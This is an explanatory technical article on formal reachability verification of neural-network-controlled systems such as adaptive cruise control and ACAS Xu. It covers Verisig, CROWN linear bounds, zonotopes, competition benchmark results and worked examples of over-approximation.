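# Reachability analysis of systems controlled by neural networks: Verisig, POLAR and linear over-approximation

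## The control loop, its reachable set and the possible verdicts

Reachability analysis is a method of formal verification, which proves facts about a system mathematically, whereas testing only samples its behaviour. The analysis takes a system that changes over time, such as a car, a drone or an insulin pump, and a range of starting conditions, and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. If that set contains no dangerous state, the system is safe for the period the computation covers. Since the late 2010s, researchers have extended the method to systems controlled by neural networks. The best-known tools include Verisig, which rewrites the network as differential equations, and POLAR, which approximates it with polynomials. A third family of methods bounds the network's output between two linear functions.

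### Plant, controller and closed loop

In adaptive cruise control, for example, a car travels at a set speed and must keep its distance from the car ahead, even if that car suddenly brakes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this problem among the twelve benchmarks of an annual competition for verification tools.

The plant is the physical system being controlled, here the two cars. Its state is a list of six numbers that determine how it will move next: the position, velocity and acceleration of each car. Differential equations describe how these change. The controller is a trained neural network, which in this benchmark has five layers of 20 neurons each. Ten times a second, it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own velocity, the distance to the car ahead and the relative velocity, and outputs a single acceleration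 command. The command stays constant until the next reading a tenth of a second later. This interval is called the control step. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the plant supplies measurements to the controller and the controller sends commands back. The benchmark asks whether the distance stays above a safe minimum for five seconds, or fifty control steps.

The networks in this field are mostly feedforward networks, which pass their input through a sequence of layers without loops. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) defines a layer as h(y) = a(Wy + b). The layer multiplies its input y by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies an activation function a to each result. Training chooses the weights and offsets, which are then fixed before verification begins. The activation functions make the network flexible but also hard to verify, because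 without them the whole network would reduce to a single linear function.

Three activations are common:

- **ReLU**, max{0, y}, leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear: its input space falls into regions, and on each region the network is an ordinary linear function. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of neurons.
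- **Sigmoid**, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 along a smooth S-shaped curve. It is steepest at zero and almost flat far away from it.
- **Tanh**, (e^y − e^(−y))/(e^y + e^(−y)), has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. Like the sigmoid it is curved everywhere, so a straight line can bound it on an interval but can never match it exactly.

A much smaller loop has the same structure and can be worked out by hand. Its state is a single number x. At each control step, the plant adds the control action u to the state, so the next state is x⁺ = x + u. The network has two ReLU neurons and computes u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). Only the first neuron is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. In both cases u = −0.5x, so each control step halves the state.

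### The reachable set

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the closed loop as a single map, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller and f is the plant. The reachable set after no steps is the set of possible starting states, R₀ = X₀, and the reachable set after k + 1 steps is the image of the previous one, Rₖ₊₁ = g(Rₖ). In the small loop, X₀ = [−1, 1] gives R₁ = [−0.5, 0.5], R₂ = [−0.25, 0.25] and so on. For a real vehicle, the states between two control steps also matter, because a collision can happen there.

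The loop is safe up to a horizon of T steps if none of the sets R₀, …, R_T intersects the set of unsafe states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls this the avoid property and pairs it with a reach property, which requires every trajectory to also enter a goal set within the horizon. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the forward reachable set from the backward one, which contains the states from which the system could end up in a given target region. If the target is the unsafe set, safety means that no starting state belongs to the backward set.

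Simulation can miss a violation because each run follows one starting state, and X₀ contains infinitely many. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example with four modes of operation, each with its own equations. Only six of 5,000 trajectories with random starting conditions entered one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random runs missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

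In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) measured how often random simulations found near mid-air collisions in a system that issues turn commands to unmanned aircraft to keep them from colliding with others. The early prototype of ACAS Xu compressed a very large table of rules by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained on average 17.07 near mid-air collisions. With the vertical gap closing during the encounter, the average was 0.07, which means that at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. A backward search from the collision states found real violations in this second kind of encounter, which a single batch of simulations would most likely have missed. In one of them, the system's own aircraft flew at 964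 feet per second, whereas in the simulated collisions of the same kind it never flew faster than 343.

Computing the reachable set exactly is often impractical. It is trivial for the small loop, and Bak and Tran note that it is possible in principle for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, though it takes a lot of computation when the set of starting states is large. With nonlinear equations of motion, there is usually no formula for where the plant will be a tenth of a second later from a single starting state, let alone from a whole set of them. Exact analysis can be hard even for the network on its own. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) studies the problem of deciding whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given set. This problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

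Reachability is harder to analyze once the loop is closed. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that the problem is undecidable for ReLU controllers even when the plant is trivial, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. A network whose outputs affect its later inputs behaves like a recurrent network, which can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple machine that can run any program. An algorithm for reachability could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. The result depends on runs of unlimited length. With a linear plant and a fixed number of steps, one can unroll the loop into a single larger ReLU network, and the problem becomes decidable again, though each added step requires more computation.

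### Enclosures and the three verdicts

A practical alternative to computing the reachable set exactly is to compute an enclosure, or over-approximation, which is a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and has a simpler shape, such as a box. If the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, but a sound method may fail to verify a safe one. A tool that always answered "the system might be anywhere" would be sound but useless, so most of the research effort goes into making enclosures tight. Soundness is also relative to a model. If the equations describe a car's brakes incorrectly, a correct proof about the model may not hold for the real car. In a review of methods that push sets forward step by step, Manganaris and colleagues consider these methods' dependence on highly accurate,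 deterministic models a fundamental limitation.

In the small loop, suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and a tool correctly computes that u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two intervals gives the enclosure [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, but the true reachable set is [−0.5, 0.5]. The enclosure is three times as wide as the true set because the addition allows x = 1 to occur with u = 0.5, a combination the controller never produces.

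Depending on what counts as unsafe, the tool can now return any of three verdicts.

*Verified* means the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe set at any time in the horizon. If the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 2, the interval [−1.5, 1.5] proves that the first step is safe.

*Falsified* means that the tool has found an actual trajectory from a permitted starting state into the unsafe set. For example, if the unsafe region is x ≥ 0.45, the trajectory starting at x = 1 violates the requirement because it reaches 0.5. An overlap between the enclosure and the unsafe set does not prove a violation, because the overlap may contain only states that never occur. Tools therefore look for violations separately, usually by simulation. Because ordinary simulation has numerical errors, CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses reachability analysis to recompute any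 simulated run that breaks the requirement.

The verdict is *unknown* in all remaining cases. If the unsafe region is x ≥ 1.2, the enclosure [−1.5, 1.5] overlaps it, although no trajectory comes near it. More computation can sometimes resolve an unknown verdict, for example by splitting the starting interval in two and analyzing each half separately. From [0, 1], the action lies in [−0.5, 0] and the next state in [−0.5, 1]. From [−1, 0], the next state lies in [−1, 0.5]. Together the halves give [−1, 1], which stays below 1.2, so the verdict changes to verified even though the system is the same.

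The 2026 competition results of Sasaki and colleagues include all three verdicts. Besides CORA, the results table covers CROWN-Reach, which builds on linear bounds, and JuliaReach, a suite written in Julia.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | verified (3.2 s) | verified (2.9 s) | verified (0.5 s) |
| Airplane | falsified (6.8 s) | falsified (6.1 s) | falsified (1.9 s) |
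| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown (5.6 s) | verified (67 s) | verified (825 s) |
| Quadrotor | verified (33 s) | verified (3,466 s) | unknown (9.5 s) |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown (95 s) | no result listed | unknown (7.5 s) |

The pendulum and the quadrotor meet their safety specifications, since at least one sound tool proved it, but another tool returned "unknown" for each. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor correct only from a set of starting states a hundred times narrower in each of the six dimensions that vary. In the docking problem, simulations of the spacecraft look stable, but CORA's enclosure blows up over the forty-second manoeuvre, and JuliaReach succeeds only with half the range of initial velocities. The controller may well be safe on the full set, but no tool in the competition has proved it.

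### The network alone and the network in its loop

Much of the work on verifying neural networks is open-loop verification, which checks whether a network's outputs satisfy some condition for all inputs in a given region, without considering the plant. Ivanov and colleagues state this and the safety of the closed loop as separate problems. Open-loop verification has its own competition, VNN-COMP.

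A bound on the network's output does not establish that the closed loop is safe. If the actuator in the hand-worked loop is connected the wrong way round, the plant computes x⁺ = x − u. The network is unchanged, so u still stays within [−0.5, 0.5] whenever x is in [−1, 1], but each step now multiplies the state by 1.5. From x = 1, the state goes to 1.5 and then to 2.25, past a safety limit of 2 that the original loop never approaches. After the first step, the state is already outside [−1, 1], the region for which the bound was proved.

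The same gap exists in a real design, ACAS Xu. One of the standard properties checked on its networks requires a turn command when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Running the network once is enough to check whether a given input satisfies this property. But as Bak and Tran point out, the property doesn't cover how the aircraft responds or what the next command will be a second later. Their closed-loop analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant response to commands and an intruder flying in a straight line, and still found collisions. In one, the system's own aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network commands a turn back into it.

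Safety depends on the closed-loop question, but the tools for answering it are weaker than open-loop verifiers. Open-loop verifiers run on graphics processors and scale to large networks, while Akinwande and colleagues describe closed-loop tools as having to trade precision against size. No network in the 2026 closed-loop competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the repeated interaction between network and plant. The excess in one step's enclosure becomes part of the next step's input, so it has more steps in which to grow when a controller acts very often, such as the one that balances a pole on a cart by acting every 0.02 seconds.

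### Whether the system is safe, and how probably

All the verdicts so far answer a yes-or-no question. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, call this qualitative verification. They contrast it with quantitative verification, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system stays out of the unsafe set. These bounds add little when the starting state determines the whole trajectory, because that trajectory either enters the unsafe set or does not. Zhi and colleagues, however, add random errors to the state that the controller receives, so one starting state can lead to many trajectories. Their strictest requirement is almost-sure safety, which means that the probability of ever entering the unsafe set is zero. For a pole on a cart, they could prove this with errors of up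 to 0.01. At 0.03 some simulated runs failed and the yes-or-no question was no longer useful, but an engineer could still use a guaranteed bound on the probability of failure to judge whether the risk was tolerable.

The open issues for the enclosure methods are how long a time horizon a proof can cover and how it treats noise. Zhi and colleagues criticize Verisig and POLAR for handling only bounded time and leaving out perturbations.

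## Writing down the system, the property and the horizon

Before running any tool, the user has to specify the plant equations, the measurements the controller receives, the control period, the initial set, the property to prove and the horizon. Bounded time and the absence of noise are partly results of these choices. Changing one of them can turn a verified result into a falsified one, even with the same network.

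### The plant and what the controller receives

A continuous-time plant is a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the rate of change of the state x under the action u. A discrete-time plant gives the next state directly. Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, is of this kind. An underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to climb one of them, and its position p and velocity v follow

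p⁺ = p + v,  v⁺ = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025·cos(3p).

A hybrid plant switches between several sets of equations. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) describes it by a list of modes, each with its own differential equation, and rules for when the plant may jump between modes and which variables change value at the jump. Even Mountain Car is hybrid in its full form, because the simulator limits the velocity to between −0.07 and 0.07 and the position to between −1.2 and 0.6.

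The measurement function y = g(x) turns the state into the network's input. Often y is just x. For a model racing car in the Verisig 2.0 benchmarks, y is a list of 21 distances from a laser scanner. Cameras are much harder to model because there is no established way to describe mathematically every image a camera might record. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a wing-mounted camera. Following earlier work, they replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading. Any proof then applies to the generated images, so its value for the real aircraft depends on how well those images match the camera's.

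Most controllers are digital and, like the one for cruise control, hold each action until the next reading. Engineers call this sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, build it into the equations by adding u to the state and setting its derivative to zero for the length of one period. They also assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast its output can change with its input. The differential equation then has exactly one solution from each starting point, and the loop becomes

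xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ)),

where f now stands for running the plant for one period and π for the measurement followed by the network. Each state has exactly one successor. The reachable set at a given time contains many states only because the initial set does.

Several formulations relax this by adding a bounded disturbance to the plant, which gives a state more than one successor, but the state still determines the action. The state does not always determine the action in VerticalCAS, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, where a network advises a pilot to climb or descend and the pilot may follow most advisories with any of three accelerations. The organizers let tools that cannot efficiently handle all of these choices use a single fixed rule, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Sasaki and colleagues report that, for an aircraft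 initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA verifies the system under the first rule and finds a violation under the second.

### The cruise control benchmark in numbers

The adaptive cruise control benchmark fixes all of these items as follows, with distances in metres and times in seconds.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Plant, for each car | ẋ = v, v̇ = a, ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where c is the commanded acceleration |
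| Lead car | c = −2 throughout |
| Network input | set speed (30), time gap (1.4), own speed, distance to the lead car, relative speed |
| Control period | 0.1 s |
| Initial set, lead car | position 90 to 110, speed 32 to 32.2, acceleration 0 |
| Initial set, own car | position 10 to 11, speed 30 to 30.2, acceleration 0 |
| Property | distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed |
| Horizon | 5 s, or 50 control steps |

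The network's first two inputs are constant and the other three vary. Neither car's acceleration is an input. The lead car's braking builds up gradually. Ignoring air drag, the car's acceleration after t seconds is −2(1 − e^(−2t)), which reaches about 86 percent of the commanded value after one second.

At the start, the distance between the cars is between 79 and 100 metres, while the required distance is about 52. A violation would mean only that the car had come closer than the required distance, not that it had crashed. The unsafe condition, x_lead − x_own − 1.4·v_own < 10, is linear in the state, which makes it easy to check. A tool only needs a lower bound on the left-hand side over the whole enclosure. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, the speed limit rises with the distance to the target. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the condition is nonlinear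 in the state, and Sasaki and colleagues say this is why no tool has solved the benchmark.

### Avoiding, reaching and doing both

Cruise control has only an avoid property, while other benchmarks have a reach property or both. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) combines the two by requiring the reachable set to miss the avoid set at steps 0 to N − 1 and lie entirely inside the goal set at step N. A navigation task in the competition has this form, with a robot that must keep clear of an obstacle for six seconds and be in the goal region at the end.

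The exact timing matters because "within ten seconds" lets trajectories reach the goal at different times, whereas "at ten seconds" requires all of them to be there at once. A tool that finds the whole enclosure inside the goal at one instant has proved the stronger statement. The competition still describes its properties in a plain text file. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard format, like the one open-loop verifiers already share, would make them clearer.

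Without such a format, two papers can use the same benchmark name for different claims, so a "verified" result in one does not confirm a "verified" result in the other. For example, the cruise control problem in *Verisig 2.0* starts the lead car between 90 and 91 metres, an interval one-twentieth as wide as the competition's, and requires the system to reach a small goal region rather than keep a safe distance.

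### Holding the action or updating it continuously

The small loop x⁺ = x + u describes the plant ẋ = u when the controller holds its action for one second. With u = −0.5x, a state that starts at x = 1 reaches 0.5 after one second. If the controller instead updated its action continuously, the state would follow ẋ = −0.5x and reach e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The held action reduces x faster because it stays at −0.5, while the continuous action weakens as x shrinks. A property requiring x to be at most 0.55 after one second therefore holds for the sample-and-hold loop but not for the continuous loop.

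Holding the action for too long destabilizes a loop that would settle under continuous control. With a period of T seconds, each step multiplies the state by 1 − 0.5T. At T = 5 the factor is −1.5, so the state overshoots zero and moves further away at each step.

The same kind of disagreement appears in the competition's single pendulum benchmark. A network applies a torque every 0.05 seconds to a pendulum that starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify this. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback and finds a violation. In a simulation from the largest starting angle and velocity, the pendulum does not enter the safe range within half a second.

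Neither verdict is an error. In *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS*, the previous year's competition report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) attribute the same disagreement to immrax solving a different verification problem. For a pendulum with a digital controller, the sample-and-hold verdict is the relevant one. The cruise control benchmark has a larger margin, and immrax verifies it too.

One might expect the difference to disappear if the controller acted often enough. The behaviour of the two loops does converge, but the proofs get harder. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the taxiing aircraft's state space into 16,384 cells and measured the share from which they could show that it stays on the runway. They changed only how often the controller acts:

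| Controller updates | Share of cells shown safe |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The fall to zero comes from approximation error building up over more steps, not from the aircraft becoming less safe. The continuous analysis avoids this by replacing the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error margin, so an ordinary reachability tool can treat the whole loop as a differential equation.

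These percentages are less certain than full proofs. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimated the error margins from data, and the open-loop verifiers they used to check those margins returned no answer for about 80 percent of the cells. They also note that real controllers fit neither model exactly, because small timing errors make the control period fluctuate.

### Euler steps and continuous time

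Some tools work only in discrete time, so a user with a differential equation must first convert it. The competition uses the forward Euler method, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each time step Δt. This step is separate from the control period, so a controller may hold its action for a second while the plant model advances in steps of a hundredth of a second.

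Trapiello and colleagues tried several step sizes on TORA, a benchmark in which a cart on a spring carries a rotating arm. All four state variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The model violated this requirement at t = 3 with Δt = 1 second, but they verified that the requirement held with steps of 0.01 or 0.001 seconds. The network and its one-second control period were the same each time.

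The violation comes from the one-second Euler step. The cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ follow ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, apart from a small term for the arm. The true motion is a steady oscillation in which x₁² + x₂² stays constant, but an Euler step of length Δt multiplies this quantity by 1 + Δt², so a one-second step doubles it. Starting from the middle of the initial set, at (0.65, −0.65), the Euler model moves to (0, −1.3), then (−1.3, −1.3), then (−2.6, 0), which is outside the permitted range. The real cart never swings much further than 0.9. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the Euler model's swing grows by only about 10 percent over the full 20 seconds, too little to break the limit.

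A coarse time step can also hide a problem. On a version of the pendulum benchmark with starting angles up to 1.2 radians, Trapiello and colleagues required the angle to be in range at all times after 0.5 seconds. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the first state to check is at 0.55 seconds, and the property holds from there on. With steps of 0.001 seconds, they could guarantee it only from 0.516 seconds. The coarser model has no states between 0.5 and 0.516 seconds, so it cannot violate the property there.

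Continuous-time analysis avoids both problems by enclosing the solution of the differential equation. For each control period, the algorithm of Kochdumper and colleagues computes one set of reachable states for the next sampling instant and another for all the times in between. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) approximates the solution by a polynomial and adds an interval large enough to contain the approximation error. A poor choice of numerical step then widens the enclosure or slows the computation, but it cannot produce a false proof.

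Discrete time is still the right choice for a plant that is already discrete, such as Mountain Car. For any other plant, a discrete-time proof applies to the original continuous equations only if the user also bounds the error from converting them to discrete time. Trapiello and colleagues chose small steps to make it negligible, which is reasonable engineering but does not prove a bound on the error.

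### From "for all time" to a finite horizon

Both Verisig papers state the goal as a property that must hold for all t ≥ 0, but the case studies in the first paper cover only finite horizons. Ivanov and colleagues verified a quadrotor over 30 control steps, and proved for most starting positions in Mountain Car that the car reaches the top in at most 100 steps. A finite horizon is enough for Mountain Car because the task ends when the car reaches the top. An avoid property has no such natural end, and the quadrotor proof does not cover behavior after step 30.

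The horizon is finite partly because no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a property holds over unlimited time. A more practical reason is that the standard method computes reachable sets one after another, so without an additional argument it would never finish. The sets also tend to become less accurate as the computation continues. *Verisig 2.0* attributes this to the wrapping effect, in which a tool must repeatedly enclose the reachable set in a shape it can compute with, and each enclosure adds some excess.

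Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, state the resulting guarantee separately for each time t: the system cannot reach any state outside the set computed for that time. A user who reports a proof should therefore state the horizon along with the other assumptions. For cruise control, the full claim is that the modelled distance stays above the safe minimum for five seconds from every starting state in the listed intervals, provided that the lead car brakes as specified, measurements are exact and the controller issues a new command every 0.1 seconds.

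The claim would be considerably different without its last three words. Suppose we replaced the network with a device that kept the rear car at its initial speed. In the worst case, the cars start 79 metres apart and the rear car travels at 30.2 metres per second. After five seconds they would still be about 67.5 metres apart, which is more than the required 52.3, so the device would pass the benchmark. But if the lead car kept braking, the distance would fall below the minimum after about 6.7 seconds.

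The user also cannot apply the five-second proof a second time, because it covers only starting speeds between 32 and 32.2 metres per second, and the lead car has slowed to about 23 by the end of the first five seconds.

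## Enclosing the network's output between linear bounds

Once the user has specified the system, the tool has to enclose the network's output over a box of states. Interval propagation, the simplest method, gives only a range of possible actions, not which actions go with which states. Linear bounds describe approximately how the action depends on the state, and they take little enough computation to be used on networks with thousands of neurons.

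### Interval propagation

Interval propagation repeats the network's calculation with ranges in place of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. A positive weight scales both ends of a range, and a negative weight also swaps them. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so applying them to the two ends of a range gives the range of the result.

For the small loop with x between −1 and 1, this gives the familiar range for u:

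x ∈ [−1, 1] and −x ∈ [−1, 1]

ReLU(x) ∈ [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) ∈ [0, 1]

u ∈ −0.5·[0, 1] + 0.5·[0, 1] = [−0.5, 0.5]

This range is exact. The enclosure [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state is wider than the true set, [−0.5, 0.5], only because adding x to the range treats u as independent of x. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compares this to treating the controller as an adversary. At every state, the analysis allows the worst action that the network outputs anywhere in the box.

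The same loss can occur inside the network. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, so the result depends on how one writes the formula. If x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 4] for (x₁ + x₂)², but [−2, 4] for the equivalent x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². In a typical network, every neuron in the first layer uses the same inputs, and later layers combine the results many times.

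Smaller boxes reduce the over-approximation. Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed a version of Mountain Car in which the network chooses among three actions. They assumed that any action the network could choose somewhere in a box could occur at every point in it, and still proved that the car always reaches the top. The proof used 341,523 boxes, even though the system has only two state variables.

### A line above and a line below each neuron

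The CROWN method bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed it to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer (*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018). It starts by bounding each neuron separately.

Let y be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU neuron, and suppose that y lies between l and h. If l is at least zero, the neuron outputs y. If h is at most zero, it outputs zero. The neuron is then called stable, and a single line describes it exactly. If the range includes numbers on both sides of zero, the neuron is unstable and needs two lines:

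αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (h, h). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is a free choice. It matches the ReLU exactly for negative y if α is 0, and for positive y if α is 1.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, h/(h − l). Zhang and colleagues instead set the lower line's slope α to 1 if h is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On image classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, their method guaranteed robustness to input changes 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did, but took roughly twice as long.

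Sigmoid and tanh curve upward below zero and downward above it. If the input range is entirely positive, the lower line is the chord between the curve's endpoints and the upper line is a tangent. If the range is entirely negative, the chord is the upper line and the tangent is the lower one. If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the curve's left endpoint and is tangent to the curve to the right of zero, while the lower line starts at the right endpoint and is tangent to the left of zero. These tangent points have no simple formula, so the program finds them by binary search. Zhang and colleagues report that these activations add only about 20 percent to the computing time.

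For y between −1 and 1, this construction places tanh(y) between 0.816y − 0.055 and 0.816y + 0.055. For y between −3 and 3, the lines are 0.439y − 0.323 and 0.439y + 0.323. Tripling the width of the input range makes the vertical gap between the lines about six times as large.

### The backward pass

CROWN combines these lines by working backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each positively weighted neuron with its upper line and each negatively weighted neuron with its lower line. To get a lower bound, it makes the opposite choices.

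The output now lies below a linear function of the sums entering the last hidden layer. Those sums are linear functions of the previous layer's outputs, so the method substitutes them and repeats the process until only the network's input is left. Li and colleagues write out one such step. If the output is F = c·ReLU(y) and y = Wz, where z is the previous layer's output, then

F ≤ (c⁺A_U + c⁻A_L)Wz + c⁺b_U + c⁻b_L.

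Here c⁺ contains the positive weights in c and c⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A_U and b_U hold the slopes and offsets of the upper lines, and A_L and b_L those of the lower lines. At the end, the whole network satisfies

C_L x + d_L ≤ π(x) ≤ C_U x + d_U

for every x in the box. An input usually reaches the output by many routes through the network. The backward pass adds up the weights along these routes, so that they can cancel, before it inserts any range for x. Interval propagation inserts the range at the start and loses the cancellation.

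The lines for each neuron depend on l and h, which the tool must also compute. The usual way is to run a backward pass from every neuron in turn, beginning with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They note that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

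### The one-dimensional example, line by line

In the small loop, both neurons are unstable on [−1, 1], with l = −1 and h = 1. The upper line is therefore 0.5y + 0.5. With α = 0.5, as in Fast-Lin, the bounds on the two neurons are

0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

The first neuron has weight −0.5 in the output and the second has weight 0.5. The upper bound on u therefore uses the lower line of the first neuron and the upper line of the second:

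u ≤ −0.5·(0.5x) + 0.5·(−0.5x + 0.5) = −0.5x + 0.25

The lower bound uses the other two lines:

u ≥ −0.5·(0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5·(−0.5x) = −0.5x − 0.25

Together they give u ∈ −0.5x + [−0.25, 0.25]. Adding x gives the next state:

x⁺ ∈ 0.5x + [−0.25, 0.25], which lies within [−0.75, 0.75].

This is half as wide as the interval result, because the term −0.5x cancels half of the x that the plant adds. For u alone, however, the linear bound is worse, since it allows any action from −0.75 to 0.75.

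Other choices of the lower slope give different results:

| Method | Bounds on u | Range of u | Range of x⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none in terms of x | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Lines, α = 0 | −0.25x ± 0.25 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 1] |
| Lines, α = 0.5 | −0.5x ± 0.25 | [−0.75, 0.75] | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| Lines, α = 1 | −0.75x ± 0.25 | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

Zhang and colleagues' rule selects α = 1, which gives the exact next set here but would not for every plant. With the miswired actuator, where x⁺ = x − u, the true next set is [−1.5, 1.5]. A slope of 0 gives this set exactly, while a slope of 1 gives [−2, 2]. The best lower slope therefore depends on how u affects the next state, which a rule based only on the neuron cannot take into account. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient-based optimization to tighten the final bound.

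Splitting the starting set at zero removes the problem, because both neurons are then stable on each half. On [0, 1], the bounds reduce to u = −0.5x and the next set is [0, 0.5]. Together, the two halves give the exact next set, [−0.5, 0.5], whereas interval arithmetic gave [−1, 1] after the same split.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set that keeps similar information in a different form. It consists of all points

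c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + ξₙgₙ, with every ξᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the center and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. A network's weights and offsets turn one zonotope into another exactly. An unstable ReLU does not, so the tool encloses it between two parallel lines and adds a generator for the gap.

The small loop starts from x = ξ₁. With a slope of 0.5, the two neurons become

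ReLU(x) = 0.25 + 0.5ξ₁ + 0.25ξ₂

ReLU(−x) = 0.25 − 0.5ξ₁ + 0.25ξ₃

where ξ₂ and ξ₃ stand for the unknown positions within the two strips. The output is u = −0.5ξ₁ − 0.125ξ₂ + 0.125ξ₃, and the next state is x⁺ = 0.5ξ₁ − 0.125ξ₂ + 0.125ξ₃. Its largest possible value is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.75, the same as with parallel lines, because x and u share the symbol ξ₁.

The two methods can differ on deeper networks. A zonotope is propagated forward through the network, so the tool has to fix each strip without regard to later layers. Shen and Chou observe that the errors of such forward methods accumulate, and that a backward pass often gives much tighter bounds with moderately more computation. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network, and CORA uses a polynomial extension of them.

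### Joining the bounds to the plant

In discrete time, the plant and the network can be bounded together. auto_LiRPA, the software library behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, treats the map g(x) = f(x, π(x)) as one chain of elementary operations. It bounds the plant's nonlinear operations as it does the neurons, using chords and tangents for a sine and planes above and below for a product of two variables. The backward pass runs from the next state through both plant and network to the current state. The calculation for the small loop did this when it added x to the linear bounds on u before inserting the range of x. The resulting box, which contains the possible next states, is the input for the next step.

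A continuous-time plant usually has no formula for the next state that could go into this chain, so CROWN-Reach encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models, each made of a polynomial and an error interval. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tool combines these models symbolically with the linear bounds from CROWN, so the action enters the plant equations as a function of the state. If the enclosure is too loose, the tool splits the set of states and analyzes the pieces in parallel, computing the network bounds on a graphics processor and the Taylor models on ordinary processors.

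Shen and Chou describe the connection less favorably, saying that tools of this type, including CROWN-Reach, typically turn the Taylor model into intervals before applying CROWN. The two accounts may refer to different steps, the input to CROWN and the output from it. Standard CROWN accepts only a box as input, and putting a box around the state loses any relation between, say, position and velocity. The linear bounds CROWN returns can still preserve the relation between state and action.

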